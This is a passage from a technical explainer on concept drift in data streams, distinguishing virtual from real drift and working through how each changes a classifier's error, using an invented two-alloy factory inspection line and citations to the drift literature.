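# Virtual and Real Concept Drift: Prediction Error, Scarce Labels and When to Retrain

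## What is a data stream, and what does it mean for one to drift?

A data stream is a sequence of items that arrive over time with no fixed end, such as card payments, emails, sensor readings or parts on a factory line. Each item has an input, X, which is whatever a computer can measure about it on arrival, and a true label, Y, which is what somebody wants to know about it, such as whether a payment is fraudulent or a part is sound. Concept drift is a change over time in how inputs and labels occur together. It causes trouble because people tend to train a model on old data and then keep using it on new data.

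*A Survey on Concept Drift Adaptation* (Gama, Žliobaitė and colleagues, 2013) gives the example of a chemical plant. The input is a set of sensor readings taken at 2 p.m. on 2 January, and the label is the true quality of the product at that moment, such as "good". The training data includes both, but the deployed model receives only the readings and must predict the quality. A model that picks one label from a fixed set is called a classifier.

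The true label for an input may arrive later. A shop that forecasts food sales learns the actual figure at the next time step, but a lender predicting which borrowers will go bankrupt within a year has to wait a year to find out. Read and Žliobaitė (2022), in *Learning from Data Streams*, therefore distinguish two streams. The first carries inputs that need a prediction now. The second carries inputs paired with their labels, which the model learns from, and it runs at least one step behind the first because a label that is already known doesn't need to be predicted.

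### An inspection line with two alloys

Take a factory that makes 10,000 machine parts a week. Alloy A accounts for 80% of the parts, and 5% of those are faulty. Alloy B accounts for the other 20%, and 70% of those are faulty (a dreadful alloy, but it keeps the arithmetic simple). A classifier reads which alloy each part contains, and nothing else. It calls every A part sound and every B part faulty. An average week looks like this:

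| | Faulty | Sound | Total | The classifier's mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alloy A | 400 | 7,600 | 8,000 | 400 faulty parts accepted |
| Alloy B | 1,400 | 600 | 2,000 | 600 sound parts rejected |
| Total | 1,800 | 8,200 | 10,000 | 1,000 |

A thousand mistakes in 10,000 parts is an error of 10%. Each mistake, of either kind, costs the factory 1 dollar. A true label costs 5 dollars, as much as five mistakes, because the only reliable test is to break the part. Labelling a whole week's output would cost 50,000 dollars, compared with 1,000 for the mistakes, and would leave nothing to sell. Since the test destroys the part, the label is useful only for learning about other parts.

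The numbers are invented, but real factories face much the same problem. *Smart Active Sampling to enhance Quality Assurance Efficiency* (Heistracher, Stricker and colleagues, 2022) describes production lines where destructive and metallurgical tests take place away from the line, on a sample of parts. The tests use up material and working hours, and the results come back late, so the line may go on making scrap. A trained model can assess every part at almost no extra cost, so there are far more predictions than true labels.

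### Loss and expected error

Measuring how good a classifier is requires a loss function, which scores a single prediction once the true label is known. The simplest gives 1 if the prediction and the label disagree and 0 if they agree. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) defines the risk of a predictor as its expected loss over a whole population. With the 0-or-1 loss, the risk is the probability that the model gets a new item wrong, or the expected error. The share of mistakes in any particular week will vary around the expected error by chance.

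The expected error depends on the joint distribution P(X,Y), the probability of each combination of input and label. In the factory, the probability that a part contains alloy B and is also faulty is 1,400 in 10,000, or 0.14. Any joint distribution splits into two factors:

P(X,Y) = P(X) × P(Y|X)

The first factor, P(X), is the input distribution, which describes how often each kind of input occurs, whatever its label. The second, P(Y|X), is the conditional label distribution, which gives the probability of each label for a given input. For faulty B parts, the product is 0.20 × 0.70 = 0.14, the same as before. Splitting the joint distribution as P(Y) × P(X|Y) is equally valid, but the first split suits prediction better because a classifier receives X and has to predict Y.

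Write h(x) for the model's prediction on input x. The expected error is then a weighted average, in which each kind of input counts in proportion to how often it occurs:

expected error = sum over all x of P(x) × P(Y ≠ h(x) | x)

For the two alloys, the error is 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.10. The 0.30 is the share of B parts that are sound, which the model wrongly rejects. Each term contains one number from P(X) and one from P(Y|X), so a change in either distribution can change the error.

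No model can do better than 10% with this input. Error is lowest when a model chooses the more probable label for each input, and this one already does, since A parts are sound 95% of the time and B parts are faulty 70% of the time. The remaining error comes from parts that look identical to the classifier but turn out differently. Read and Žliobaitė call it the irreducible error. Statisticians also call the lowest error that any predictor could reach the Bayes risk, and *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) treats it as an ideal benchmark for judging a real predictor. This minimum depends on what the model can measure. A scanner that detected hairline cracks might bring it well below 10% for the same parts.

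### When the distribution changes

In this literature a "concept" is the joint distribution itself. Webb, Hyde and colleagues (2015), in *Characterizing Concept Drift*, adopt that definition and say that drift has occurred between times t and u when

P<sub>t</sub>(X,Y) ≠ P<sub>u</sub>(X,Y)

They also explain why an older definition is inadequate. It treated a concept as a function that assigns exactly one label to each input. In many applications, two items with identical inputs can have different labels, as two B parts can, so no such function exists. A definition in terms of probabilities allows for this. It also counts a change in those probabilities as drift even when the most likely label stays the same. If the fault rate of alloy B fell from 70% to 60%, the best guess for a B part would still be "faulty", but the concept would have changed.

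The joint distribution P(X, Y) is the product of P(X) and P(Y|X), so it can change only if at least one of them does. Drift is virtual when only P(X) changes and real when P(Y|X) changes.

In *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift*, Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2023) attribute drift to changes in the process being observed, its environment or the sensors that record it. A review of AI in industry, *Trustworthy, responsible, ethical AI in manufacturing and supply chains* (2023), gives an example similar to the inspection line. A forging machine uses an algorithm to estimate its time to failure from the number and shape of the parts it handles. When the supplier changes and the raw material changes slightly with it, the loads on the machine rise and the estimates become misleading, even though the algorithm is the same.

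Hinder and colleagues also prove an equivalent definition, which may be the easiest to remember. If every item is stamped with its time of arrival, there is drift exactly when the data and the time are statistically dependent. In the factory, the stream has drifted if knowing the date of a part helps at all in guessing its alloy or its soundness.

Authors disagree about whether a foreseeable change should count as drift. Read and Žliobaitė reserve the term for unforeseeable changes, so they treat hotter summers and colder winters as part of the concept. Webb and colleagues use the seasons as their example of cyclical drift. The broader usage suits deployed models better, because a model trained only on summer data can go wrong in December even though the change of season was foreseeable.

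### Abrupt, gradual, incremental and recurring drift

*A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues, 2026) describes each drift by its start and end points and calls the distance between them its width.

An abrupt drift has zero width because one concept replaces another instantly. Gama and colleagues give the example of a plant that replaces a sensor with one calibrated differently. In a gradual drift, the old and new concepts coexist for a while, and items come more and more often from the new one. For example, someone reading the news may shift their interest from family houses to holiday homes but keep going back to the houses for a time. An incremental drift passes through many intermediate concepts, as when a sensor slowly wears out. In a recurring drift, an earlier concept returns. *The Window Dilemma* (Gower-Winter,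 Groen and Krempl, 2026) gives the example of public transport use on working days and at weekends.

Gradual and incremental drift are easy to confuse because both are slow. *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) defines gradual drift as a change in the odds of meeting each of two concepts, while the concepts themselves stay fixed and distinct. Suppose the factory works through its old stock of alloy B while a new supplier's metal arrives. On any given day some parts contain the old metal and some contain the new, but no part contains a blend. If a furnace slowly loses heat instead, the drift is incremental, because every day's parts differ a little from those of the day before. Webb and colleagues, however, call the mixing pattern "probabilistic drift" and use "gradual" for any drift that moves in small steps.

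A single odd item is an outlier and no reason to change a model. A short run of related odd items is harder to handle. Webb and colleagues call this a blip and give the example of Cyber Monday, when an online shop's sales look unlike those of any other day. A model that adapts to the blip may perform less well the next day.

Read and Žliobaitė remark that the literature has done very little to demonstrate which of these kinds of drift occur in practice. This is hard to do partly because we can observe only a finite batch of items from a distribution, and the choice of batch affects the result. Gower-Winter and colleagues give the example of a quantity whose mean climbs in small steps from 0 to 10 over 100 time steps. If an analyst splits the record in half, the averages of the two halves differ by about 5, although the mean rose by 10 from start to finish. An analyst who saw only the two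 halves might also mistake the slow climb for a single jump.

### Test-then-train evaluation

Researchers usually measure error on static data with cross-validation, which repeatedly shuffles the data, trains a model on one portion and tests it on the rest. On a stream, this could train a model on Thursday's items and test it on Tuesday's. Researchers who work with streams mostly use test-then-train evaluation instead. Gama and colleagues describe the underlying loop in three steps. First, a new input arrives and the current model makes a prediction. Second, the true label arrives and gives the loss on that prediction. Third, the labelled item becomes available for updating the model, and the next input arrives. The measured error is the average loss per item.

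Each item is used to test the model before it is used for training, so no labelled data has to be set aside. The method is also called "prequential", which Dawid, in *Prequential Analysis*, explains as a blend of "predictive" and "sequential". Dawid argues for it on the grounds that no observation contributes to its own forecast, which removes one common source of overly optimistic results. The scoring works equally well for a model that never updates. The inspector only has to record the classifier's prediction before breaking the part.

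An average error over the whole history is slow to reflect drift. Suppose the inspection model has run at 10% error for 50 weeks, and in week 51 the error jumps to 30%. Even if every part had a label, the average over all 51 weeks would be only 10.4%. One remedy is to average over a sliding window of recent items. Another is a fading factor, which slightly reduces the weight of each old item whenever a new one arrives. *A Survey on Semi-Supervised Learning for Delayed Partially Labelled Data Streams* (2021) mentions a third, which alternates windows for training with windows for testing only, but this wastes labelled items the model could have learned from.

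Giving older predictions less weight makes an error estimate react faster, but it reacts to chance errors as readily as to drift. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (Prati and de Faria, 2026) gives a toy stream of eight items in which the classifier gets the third and seventh wrong. Right after the seventh, the plain average error is 2 in 7, or 29%. With a fading factor of one half, which halves every weight at each step, the estimate is just over 50%. After the eighth prediction, which is correct, the plain average falls to 25% and the faded estimate to 27%. A factor nearer to 1 gives a steadier estimate that responds more slowly.

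Test-then-train also assumes that every label arrives immediately, which *When Does Oversampling Help* (2026) calls a strong assumption. The assumption fails on the inspection line, where most parts never get a label.

### The operator's problem

Suppose the operator pays for 100 tests a week, on parts picked at random. That costs 500 dollars, half as much as the model's mistakes. If the expected error is still 10%, about 10 of the 100 predictions will be wrong, but chance alone could easily make it 5 or 15. So a moderate rise in error might go unnoticed for weeks, and a run of bad luck might make a sound model look broken.

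The classifier reads the alloy of every part, though, so the operator has a complete and free record of the inputs, P(X). One Monday the share of alloy B starts to climb. A drift detector, a rule that monitors the stream and raises an alarm when the distribution or the error appears to have changed, would probably go off. Gower-Winter and colleagues point out that such an alarm settles little, because some drifts matter for a model and others don't. The new B parts may fail as often as the old ones did, or they may come from a better foundry and hardly fail at all. The operator has to decide whether to retrain, and the only direct evidence is the few B parts among the week's 100 tests.

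## What separates virtual drift from real drift?

On the inspection line, the input distribution P(X) has changed, and the conditional label distribution P(Y|X) may have changed with it. In general there are four cases:

| Case | Input distribution | Conditional label distribution | Example on the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| No drift | Same | Same | 20% of parts are alloy B, and 70% of those are faulty |
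| Virtual drift | Changes | Same | Alloy B rises to 40% of parts, and 70% are still faulty |
| Real drift alone | Same | Changes | Alloy B stays at 20% of parts, but only 60% are faulty |
| Mixed drift | Changes | Changes | Alloy B rises to 40% of parts, and only 60% are faulty |

Mixed drift is a form of real drift, since "real" applies to any change in P(Y|X), whether or not P(X) also changes. Webb and colleagues call real drift "subconcept drift" if it changes the label probabilities of only some inputs, and "full-concept drift" if it changes them for every input. Their example of subconcept drift is a new form of financial fraud, which changes the probability of fraud for transactions that resemble it, while older forms of fraud continue as before.

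### The same distinction as independence

The definition of drift as dependence between the data and the time of arrival, T, can be split in the same way:

- P(X) is constant exactly when X is independent of T.
- There is no real drift exactly when Y is independent of T given X.

The second condition means that once you know which alloy a part contains, knowing its date doesn't help you predict whether it is faulty. In symbols, P(Y|X,T) = P(Y|X). If both conditions hold, there is no drift.

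The words "given X" matter because Y can depend on T even when the drift is virtual. Suppose alloy B rises from 20% to 40% of parts and both fault rates stay the same. The overall share of faulty parts rises from 18% to 31%, because 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.70 = 0.31. Y now depends on T, since a part's date alone would help someone guess whether it is faulty. But the date would add nothing if they also knew the alloy, so the drift is virtual even though the share of faulty parts has risen.

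The second condition should be that real drift is equivalent to Y and T being dependent given X. In their survey, Hinder and colleagues instead equate real drift with independence given X. This is presumably a slip, since the same passage correctly equates drift in general with dependence.

### Where the terms came from

*Learning under Concept Drift* (Žliobaitė, 2010) credits the term "concept drift" to Jeffrey Schlimmer and Richard Granger. Their paper *Incremental Learning from Noisy Data* (1986) looked at how a program can learn a rule from examples when some of the examples are wrong and the rule may change. Another of their papers from that year, *Beyond Incremental Processing*, describes the difficulty of working out whether a failed prediction is noise or the start of drift.

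The program STAGGER was tested on toy blocks of different sizes, colours and shapes. The correct rule was "small and red" at first, then "green or circular", and finally "medium or large". In today's terms this is real drift, because a small red square went from a yes to a no although the block itself had not changed.

Widmer and Kubat's *Effective Learning in Dynamic Environments by Explicit Context Tracking* (1993) distinguished real from virtual drift, but differently from most later authors. For them, real drift reflects a change in the world, such as a change in what people count as a fancy skirt or as conservatism, while virtual drift occurs only in the computer's model of the world. They gave two main causes of virtual drift. The training examples may arrive in a skewed order, so that some types of item bunch together, or the inputs may leave out something relevant, perhaps because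 it is too expensive to measure.

A skewed order changes P(X) over the course of the stream, so it still counts as virtual drift. But if an input is missing from the data, a change in that input can change the label probabilities for the measured inputs, which is real drift by the modern test. Some of what Widmer and Kubat called virtual drift is therefore what most people would now call real drift.

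The definitions in the table above come from the survey by Gama and colleagues. They do not depend on whether the cause of the drift lies in the world or in the model, and an analyst needs only the two distributions to apply them.

### Label shift

Label shift doesn't fit into a single row of the table. It is a change in P(Y), the overall frequency of each label, while P(X|Y) stays the same. This definition suits cases where the label causes the input. During a flu epidemic, for example, more patients have flu, but flu produces the same symptoms as before.

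Suppose the share of faulty parts on the inspection line doubles from 18% to 36%, and the mix of alloys among faulty parts and among sound parts stays as it was. Alloy A used to account for 400 of the 1,800 faulty parts, or two in nine, so it now accounts for 800 of the 3,600. It used to account for 7,600 of the 8,200 sound parts, so it now accounts for about 5,932 of the 6,400. The rest are alloy B:

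| | Faulty | Sound | Total | Fault rate before | Fault rate now |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alloy A | 800 | 5,932 | 6,732 | 5% | 12% |
| Alloy B | 2,800 | 468 | 3,268 | 70% | 86% |
| Total | 3,600 | 6,400 | 10,000 | 18% | 36% |

The share of alloy A has fallen from 80% to about 67%, so P(X) has changed. Both alloys have higher fault rates, so P(Y|X) has changed as well, which makes this mixed drift.

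The pattern is easier to see in the odds of a fault, meaning the number of faulty parts for each sound one. Over the whole output, the odds rise from 18/82, or 0.22, to 36/64, or 0.56, a factor of about 2.56. Bayes' theorem implies that the odds for each alloy rise by the same factor, from 0.053 to 0.135 for alloy A and from 2.33 to 5.98 for alloy B.

Multiplying the odds makes no difference if they are zero or infinite. So if the input completely determines the label, with every A part sound and every B part faulty, label shift doesn't change P(Y|X) and the drift is virtual. At the other extreme, if the alloy has nothing to do with faults, label shift raises the fault rate of each alloy without changing the mix of alloys, P(X), so the drift is real. Most practical problems lie between these extremes, where label shift is mixed drift.

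Some authors nevertheless treat label shift as virtual. Lesort, Caccia and Rish (2021), in *Understanding Continual Learning Settings with Data Distribution Drift Analysis*, describe it as a change in P(Y) that affects neither P(X|Y) nor P(Y|X). P(Y) can change without affecting either of them only if no input can have more than one label. Their illustration meets this condition because its new classes occupy their own region of the input space. The inspection line doesn't meet it, because some B parts are sound.

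*A Systematic Study of Online Class Imbalance Learning with Concept Drift* (Wang, Minku and Yao, 2017) also gives a rising fault rate as an example of virtual drift. In its example, sensors in a smart building fail more often as damage gets worse. But unless a sensor's readings reveal its condition with certainty, P(Y|X) changes, because the same suspicious reading is more likely to mean a fault late in the process than early on.

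They call this virtual because the true decision boundary, which separates inputs with different best-guess labels, stays where it was. It does stay there on the inspection line, because A parts are still mostly sound and B parts are still mostly faulty. But label shift doesn't guarantee this. If the share of faulty parts fell below about 8.6% instead of rising, with P(X|Y) fixed as before, more than half of all B parts would be sound, and the best guess for alloy B would change from faulty to sound.

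Researchers also disagree about how narrowly to define label shift. According to Webb and colleagues, Moreno-Torres and colleagues (2012) call it "prior probability shift" and restrict it to problems in which the label causes the inputs. The 2012 paper also restricts covariate shift, its name for virtual drift, to problems in which the inputs cause the label. Webb and colleagues doubt that these restrictions are useful. In many real problems, some inputs cause the label, some are effects of it and some only share a cause with it, and many learning methods use only the correlations anyway.

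They also object to the requirement of a fixed P(X|Y). In their example, a factory makes equal numbers of products a and b, and 10% of each are defective. The factory then improves product a and halves its defect rate. This is clearly real drift, but product a now makes up a third of the defective items instead of half, so P(X|Y) has changed and the case isn't prior probability shift. The objection would hold if prior probability shift were supposed to cover every change in P(Y|X). But the term seems harmless as a name for one special pattern of change, and that pattern is worth naming because it makes the odds calculation above possible.

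### Rival definitions

The terminology is inconsistent. *From Concept Drift to Model Degradation* (2022) lists many names that researchers have used for a change in P(Y|X), including "real concept drift", "concept shift", "conditional shift", "permanent drift" and "population drift". It also lists "concept drift" both as a name for this change and as a name for any change in the joint distribution.

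Authors use the words "virtual" and "real" for different things, which is more confusing than using different names for one thing, because a reader can translate those. The table below applies four definitions to three changes on the inspection line. The first change raises alloy B to 40% of parts and leaves both fault rates unchanged. The second cuts alloy B's fault rate from 70% to 60% and leaves the mix of alloys unchanged. The third is the label shift just described.

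| Definition | More alloy B | Alloy B improves | Label shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual drift is a change in P(X) alone (Gama and colleagues) | Virtual | Real | Mixed |
| Virtual drift is any change in P(X) (Hinder and colleagues) | Virtual | Real | Virtual and real |
| Virtual drift leaves the decision boundary in place (Wang and colleagues) | Virtual | Unclear | Virtual |
| Real drift is a change in the distribution of inputs for each label (Read and Žliobaitė) | Real | Real | Virtual |

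The first two definitions differ only in wording. If every change in P(X) counts as virtual, a drift can be virtual and real at once. Webb and colleagues choose this approach so that they can say a drift includes both kinds of change, and they add the word "pure" when only one distribution has changed. Lesort and colleagues instead require P(X) to stay fixed in real drift, so they treat a mixed case as a combination of two drifts.

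The entry is "unclear" because Wang and colleagues describe real drift both as a change in P(Y|X) and as a change in the boundary. The improvement in alloy B changes P(Y|X) but not the boundary.

Read and Žliobaitė define virtual drift as a change in P(X) that doesn't affect P(X|Y), and real drift as a change in P(X|Y). If alloy B becomes more common and each alloy's fault rate stays the same, the drift is usually called virtual. Under these definitions it is real, because alloy A's share of the faulty parts falls from 22% to about 10%, which changes P(X|Y). Label shift is virtual, because by definition it keeps P(X|Y) fixed. Žliobaitė's 2010 overview reports a different usage, in which a change in P(X|Y) is virtual drift and a change in P(Y|X) is real drift.

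Žliobaitė also argues in that overview that the distinction isn't essential in practice, because P(Y|X) depends on P(X|Y) through Bayes' theorem. This is reasonable for the learning problem Žliobaitė had in mind, where the true label arrives straight after each prediction and a model can follow changes in the labels without anyone classifying the changes as real or virtual. On the inspection line, the alloys are free to observe but each label costs 5 dollars, so it matters a good deal which of the two distributions has changed. It also matters for what the operator does with old data, because labelled items from before a virtual drift may still be valid and throwing them away may be wasteful, as Wang and colleagues point out.

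Defining real drift as a change in P(Y|X) fits both of these concerns, because P(Y|X) is what old labels provide evidence about.

### Hidden contexts

Even with the definitions fixed, the same event can be real drift for one model and virtual drift for another. Suppose the metal for alloy B comes from two foundries in equal amounts. Of the parts made with metal from the northern foundry, 90% are faulty, compared with 50% for the southern foundry, which averages out at 70%. The classifier reads the alloy but not the foundry. Then the factory starts to buy three quarters of its alloy B from the south. The fault rate for alloy B becomes

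0.25 × 0.90 + 0.75 × 0.50 = 0.60

Neither foundry has changed anything, but P(Y|X) has changed for a model whose only input is the alloy, so the drift is real. If the model had also taken the foundry as an input, the label probabilities for each combination of alloy and foundry would be the same as before. Only the frequency of the combinations would have changed, so the drift would be virtual.

In general, if z stands for an unrecorded variable, then

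P(Y|x) = sum over all z of P(z|x) × P(Y|x,z)

A change in P(z|x), the mix of items that share an input x, can change P(Y|x) even if every P(Y|x,z) stays constant. A change in the population can therefore look like a change in how labels depend on inputs.

Widmer and Kubat (1996), in *Learning in the Presence of Concept Drift and Hidden Contexts*, use "hidden context" for an unrecorded influence of this kind. For instance, "mild weather" means one thing in Siberia and another in Central Africa. They also describe a working system that moved jobs between computers in a cluster when some were overloaded. Whether a computer was overloaded depended on the workload, such as how often its jobs used the disk and how much memory they needed, but the system had access only to queue lengths. As the workload changed, the same queue length could indicate overload at one time and not at another.

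In their definitions, Lesort and colleagues attribute every change in the distribution to a hidden context variable. Their example is a user's mood, which could change which recommendations the user likes. *Extracting Hidden Context* describes a method that groups stored data into stable contexts and learns a rule for each. If the method works, the analyst recovers some of the information missing from the inputs.

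Hidden contexts may also explain why du Preez, Beling and Cody (2024), in *A Systems Theoretic Approach to Online Machine Learning*, say that a change in P(X) commonly brings a change in P(Y|X) with it. They attribute this to the change in the set of inputs, but mathematically P(X) can change while P(Y|X) stays the same. Making alloy B more common, for example, doesn't make any B part more or less likely to be faulty. But one hidden cause can easily change both distributions. If the southern foundry cuts its prices, the factory may use more alloy B and also get more of it from the south.

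An analyst can formally turn any real drift into a virtual one by adding the date to the input. Each alloy on each date then has fixed label probabilities, and the only change is in which dates occur. This doesn't help the operator, because none of the old parts has a future date. Even when a drift is virtual, then, old data may not be informative about the new inputs.

### Inputs that never occurred before

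Suppose the factory introduces a third alloy, C, and half of the parts made from it are faulty. P(X) has changed. We cannot check whether P(Y|X) has changed too, because alloy C has no earlier fault rate to compare with the current one. The conditional probability is P(x,Y) divided by P(x), and both were zero for alloy C. We therefore cannot tell from the old data, however much we have, whether the drift is virtual or real.

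The problem is less obvious with a numerical input, because it is easy to extend the line past the data. Suppose the classifier also uses the casting temperature, and every part so far was cast between 700 and 750 degrees. The fault rate rose steadily over that range. A new furnace now runs at 850 degrees. The old records are compatible with a fault rate that keeps rising, levels off, or shoots up when the metal starts to burn. An engineer may have good reasons to expect one of these, but they come from metallurgy, not from the records. If parts from the new furnace fail more often than the extended line predicts, the relation may have changed, or the line may never have been right at that temperature.

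Cossu, Giannini and colleagues (2026), in *A Practical Guide to Streaming Continual Learning*, handle this by convention. They acknowledge that new inputs or new labels may in theory change P(Y|X), but reserve "real drift" for a change in the decision boundary among inputs that have occurred before. Drift that leaves the classification of those inputs unchanged is virtual, so alloy C would be virtual drift whatever its fault rate. The convention is useful for deciding what a model should forget, since under virtual drift nothing it has learned is wrong, but it doesn't settle the factual question about alloy C.

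Under this rule, a new label can bring either real or virtual drift. Webb and colleagues give the example of a business that predicts which option a visitor to a web page will choose. If the business adds an option, that label's probability rises from zero. Some of the people who choose it will be just like earlier visitors who had to choose something else. For them P(Y|X) has changed, and if the new option becomes the most likely choice, the boundary has moved and Cossu and colleagues would call the drift real. By their rule, the drift is virtual if the new label appears only with new inputs.

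### Zoom-in and expansionary virtual drift

Cossu and colleagues argue that the literature treats virtual drift superficially, and they divide it into two types. In **zoom-in virtual drift**, inputs concentrate in a region that previously contained few examples. The earlier model may have learned only a rough version of the boundary there, so it may need an update even though the true boundary hasn't moved.

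For example, suppose the factory had made only 20 parts from alloy C before the classifier was trained, and that the alloy's true fault rate was 60%. The best guess for a C part is "faulty". But with only 20 examples, there is roughly a one in eight chance that most of them are sound, and the classifier would then probably learn to call C parts sound. Hardly anybody would notice the mistake while alloy C is rare. If the alloy then becomes 30% of production, the mistake becomes important, even though no fault rate has changed.

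In **expansionary virtual drift**, the inputs move into a region with no earlier examples, as with the furnace at 850 degrees. Cossu and colleagues call this drift pure if all the new items fall in that region, as they would if the factory scrapped its old furnace. If both furnaces stay in use, the stream mixes familiar and unfamiliar inputs. Virtual and real drift then occur together if the boundary among the familiar inputs also changes.

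Virtual drift can also be an artefact of the order in which data is read. Cossu and colleagues note that it is common when a program processes a large stored dataset in batches, because the data may be sorted. Widmer and Kubat described the same cause, a skewed order of examples, more than thirty years earlier.

Whether a drift is zoom-in or expansionary depends on what counts as having occurred before. This is easy to settle for a handful of alloys but much harder for photographs, which almost never repeat exactly. If only exact repeats counted, almost every new photograph would be an expansion. An analyst therefore has to choose how similar a new image must be to an old one to count as familiar, and a stricter choice can turn a zoom-in drift into an expansionary one without any change in the data.

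## How does each kind of drift change a model's error?

Write r(x) for the model's error rate on input x. The formula for expected error then becomes

expected error = sum over all x of P(x) × r(x)

On the inspection line, the model's error rate r(x) is 5% for alloy A and 30% for alloy B. Virtual drift changes the weights P(x) but neither rate. Real drift changes at least one of the rates if there are only two labels. With three or more, probability could move between two labels the model wasn't predicting without changing its error rate.

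### Splitting a change in error

Suppose the same model runs at time t and again at a later time u. Picture an intermediate week with the new mix of inputs and the old error rates. The change between t and that week comes from P(X), and the change between that week and u comes from P(Y|X):

part from P(X) = sum over all x of [P<sub>u</sub>(x) − P<sub>t</sub>(x)] × r<sub>t</sub>(x)

part from P(Y|X) = sum over all x of P<sub>u</sub>(x) × [r<sub>u</sub>(x) − r<sub>t</sub>(x)]

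The two parts add up to the total change in error. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) uses this split to diagnose models that lose accuracy in a new setting.

The part from P(X) is positive if the inputs shift towards those that the model often gets wrong. A change in the mix of the two alloys can't push the error above 30%, because the overall error is a weighted average of 5% and 30%. Real drift can push it to 100%, which would happen if every A part became faulty and every B part became sound. Real drift can also lower the error, if the labels come to match the model's predictions more often.

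### Avoidable error

A higher error doesn't mean that a new model would do better. To find that out, the operator has to compare the deployed model with the best model for the current distribution. Let p(x) be the probability that a part with input x is faulty. The best model picks the more probable label, so its error rate on x is p(x) or 1 − p(x), whichever is smaller. The avoidable error is the gap between the two models:

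avoidable error = sum over all x of P(x) × [r(x) − min(p(x), 1 − p(x))]

The bracket is zero wherever the deployed model already picks the more probable label.

The table applies this to five changes on the inspection line:

| Change | Deployed model's error | Lowest possible error | Avoidable error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 10% | 0 |
| 1. The alloys become 50/50 | 17.5% | 17.5% | 0 |
| 2. A's fault rate rises from 5% to 20% | 22% | 22% | 0 |
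| 3. A's fault rate rises from 5% to 60% | 54% | 38% | 16 points |
| 4. B's fault rate rises from 70% to 90% | 6% | 6% | 0 |
| 5. The alloys become 50/50 and A's fault rate rises to 60% | 45% | 35% | 10 points |

With equal numbers of both alloys, the model makes 1,750 mistakes a week instead of 1,000. This drift is harmful because it raises the deployed model's error, and it costs the factory another 750 dollars a week. Retraining can't recover any of that money, because the extra mistakes come from having more B parts, which are harder to judge than A parts.

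A rise in A's fault rate to 20% is real drift, but the operator is in much the same position. Four A parts in five are still sound, so accepting them is still the best decision. At 60% it no longer is. The old model accepts 4,800 faulty A parts a week, whereas a model that rejected alloy A would wrongly reject 3,200 sound ones and save 1,600 mistakes. (It would also reject every part the factory makes, so the operator may want to speak to the foundry first.)

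When B's fault rate rises to 90%, the factory makes more bad parts, but the model's error falls because the model was already rejecting all the B parts, and now more of those rejections are correct.

### When both distributions change

In the last row of the table, the error rises by 35 points, but the share due to virtual drift depends on which change is counted first. If the mix of alloys changes first, the error goes from 10% to 17.5% and then to 45%, so the change in P(X) adds 7.5 points and the change in P(Y|X) adds 27.5. If the fault rate changes first, the error goes from 10% to 54% and then down to 45%, so the change in P(Y|X) adds 44 points and the change in P(X) removes 9.

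Both calculations are correct. Alloy B is harder to judge than alloy A before A's fault rate rises and easier afterwards, so whether a shift towards B increases the model's error depends on when it happens. The two results differ by 16.5 points, which is the 30-point fall in A's share multiplied by the 55-point rise in its fault rate. The two changes produce this difference jointly, and any way of dividing it between them is a convention.

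Methods differ in how they divide the change in error between P(X) and P(Y|X). *A Counterfactual Diagnostic Framework for Explaining KS Deterioration* (2026), on credit-scoring models, accounts first for changes in the borrowers and the inputs, then attributes the rest to concept drift. On the inspection line, that order gives 7.5 points to P(X) and 27.5 to P(Y|X). Other methods, which *ShapShift* (2026) reviews, use the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that averages a factor's contribution over every possible order. Here it gives minus 0.75 points to P(X) and 35.75 to P(Y|X).

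Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, take a third approach, partly to deal with inputs, such as alloy C, that occur in only one of the two periods. They compare error rates on a shared distribution, which gives weight only to inputs that occur in both periods:

S(x) is proportional to P<sub>t</sub>(x) × P<sub>u</sub>(x) / [P<sub>t</sub>(x) + P<sub>u</sub>(x)]

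The split then has three terms. The first is the change in error from moving the old inputs to the shared distribution, with the old error rates held fixed. The second is the change from replacing the old error rates with the new ones on the shared inputs. The third is the change from moving the shared inputs to the new distribution at the new error rates. On the inspection line, the shared distribution is about 68% alloy A and 32% alloy B, and the three terms are 2.9, 37.6 and minus 5.5 percentage points.

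Cai and colleagues acknowledge that other shared distributions would also work and that the split between the two input terms can be somewhat arbitrary, but they report that their qualitative conclusions aren't very sensitive to the choice. That holds here too, since real drift is the main cause in all four calculations. The calculations differ on whether the change in alloys did any harm. Someone who only needs to decide about a new model doesn't have to settle this, because the avoidable error is 10 points whatever order the changes came in.

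### Is virtual drift harmless?

Real drift doesn't always move the true decision boundary. For example, A's fault rate can rise to 20% without moving it. However, Oliveira, Minku and Oliveira (2021) observe in *Tackling Virtual and Real Concept Drifts* that most research has concentrated on real drift on the grounds that it moves the boundary and virtual drift doesn't, and *Drift Happens* (2026) restates this view of the two kinds.

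If a model already picks the more probable label for every input, it will still do so no matter how the mix of inputs changes. Virtual drift therefore can't create avoidable error for such a model, but it can still raise the total error, as the extra alloy B does.

Real models rarely meet that condition, because they learn from a limited number of examples. The classifier that learned from 20 unrepresentative examples to label alloy C parts as sound gets 60% of them wrong, while the best model would get 40% wrong. This difference adds 0.04 percentage points of avoidable error to the overall rate when one part in 500 is made of alloy C, and 6 points if alloy C grows to 30% of production.

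Oliveira and colleagues found both versions of this problem when they ran two adaptive classifiers on artificial streams. One classifier, which selects from a pool of stored models, had learned the wrong class boundary in a region without examples and had to unlearn part of it after the virtual drift. The other represents each class as a set of bell-shaped clusters. Its existing clusters stayed valid, apart from some fitted to noise, and it mainly had to add clusters for the new region.

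They conclude that both kinds of drift reduce accuracy, and that the loss from virtual drift probably resembles the loss from mild real drift. This is reasonable for inputs that move into unfamiliar regions, as in their virtual streams, but virtual drift can also lower error. If alloy A rose to 90% of production, for example, the inspection error would fall to 7.5%.

### Models that are too simple

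More data wouldn't help a model that can't represent the true pattern. Suppose faults depend on a part's thickness and casting temperature. Thin parts are faulty if the metal was hot, and thick parts are faulty if it was cool. The classifier can only draw a single straight line between faulty and sound parts.

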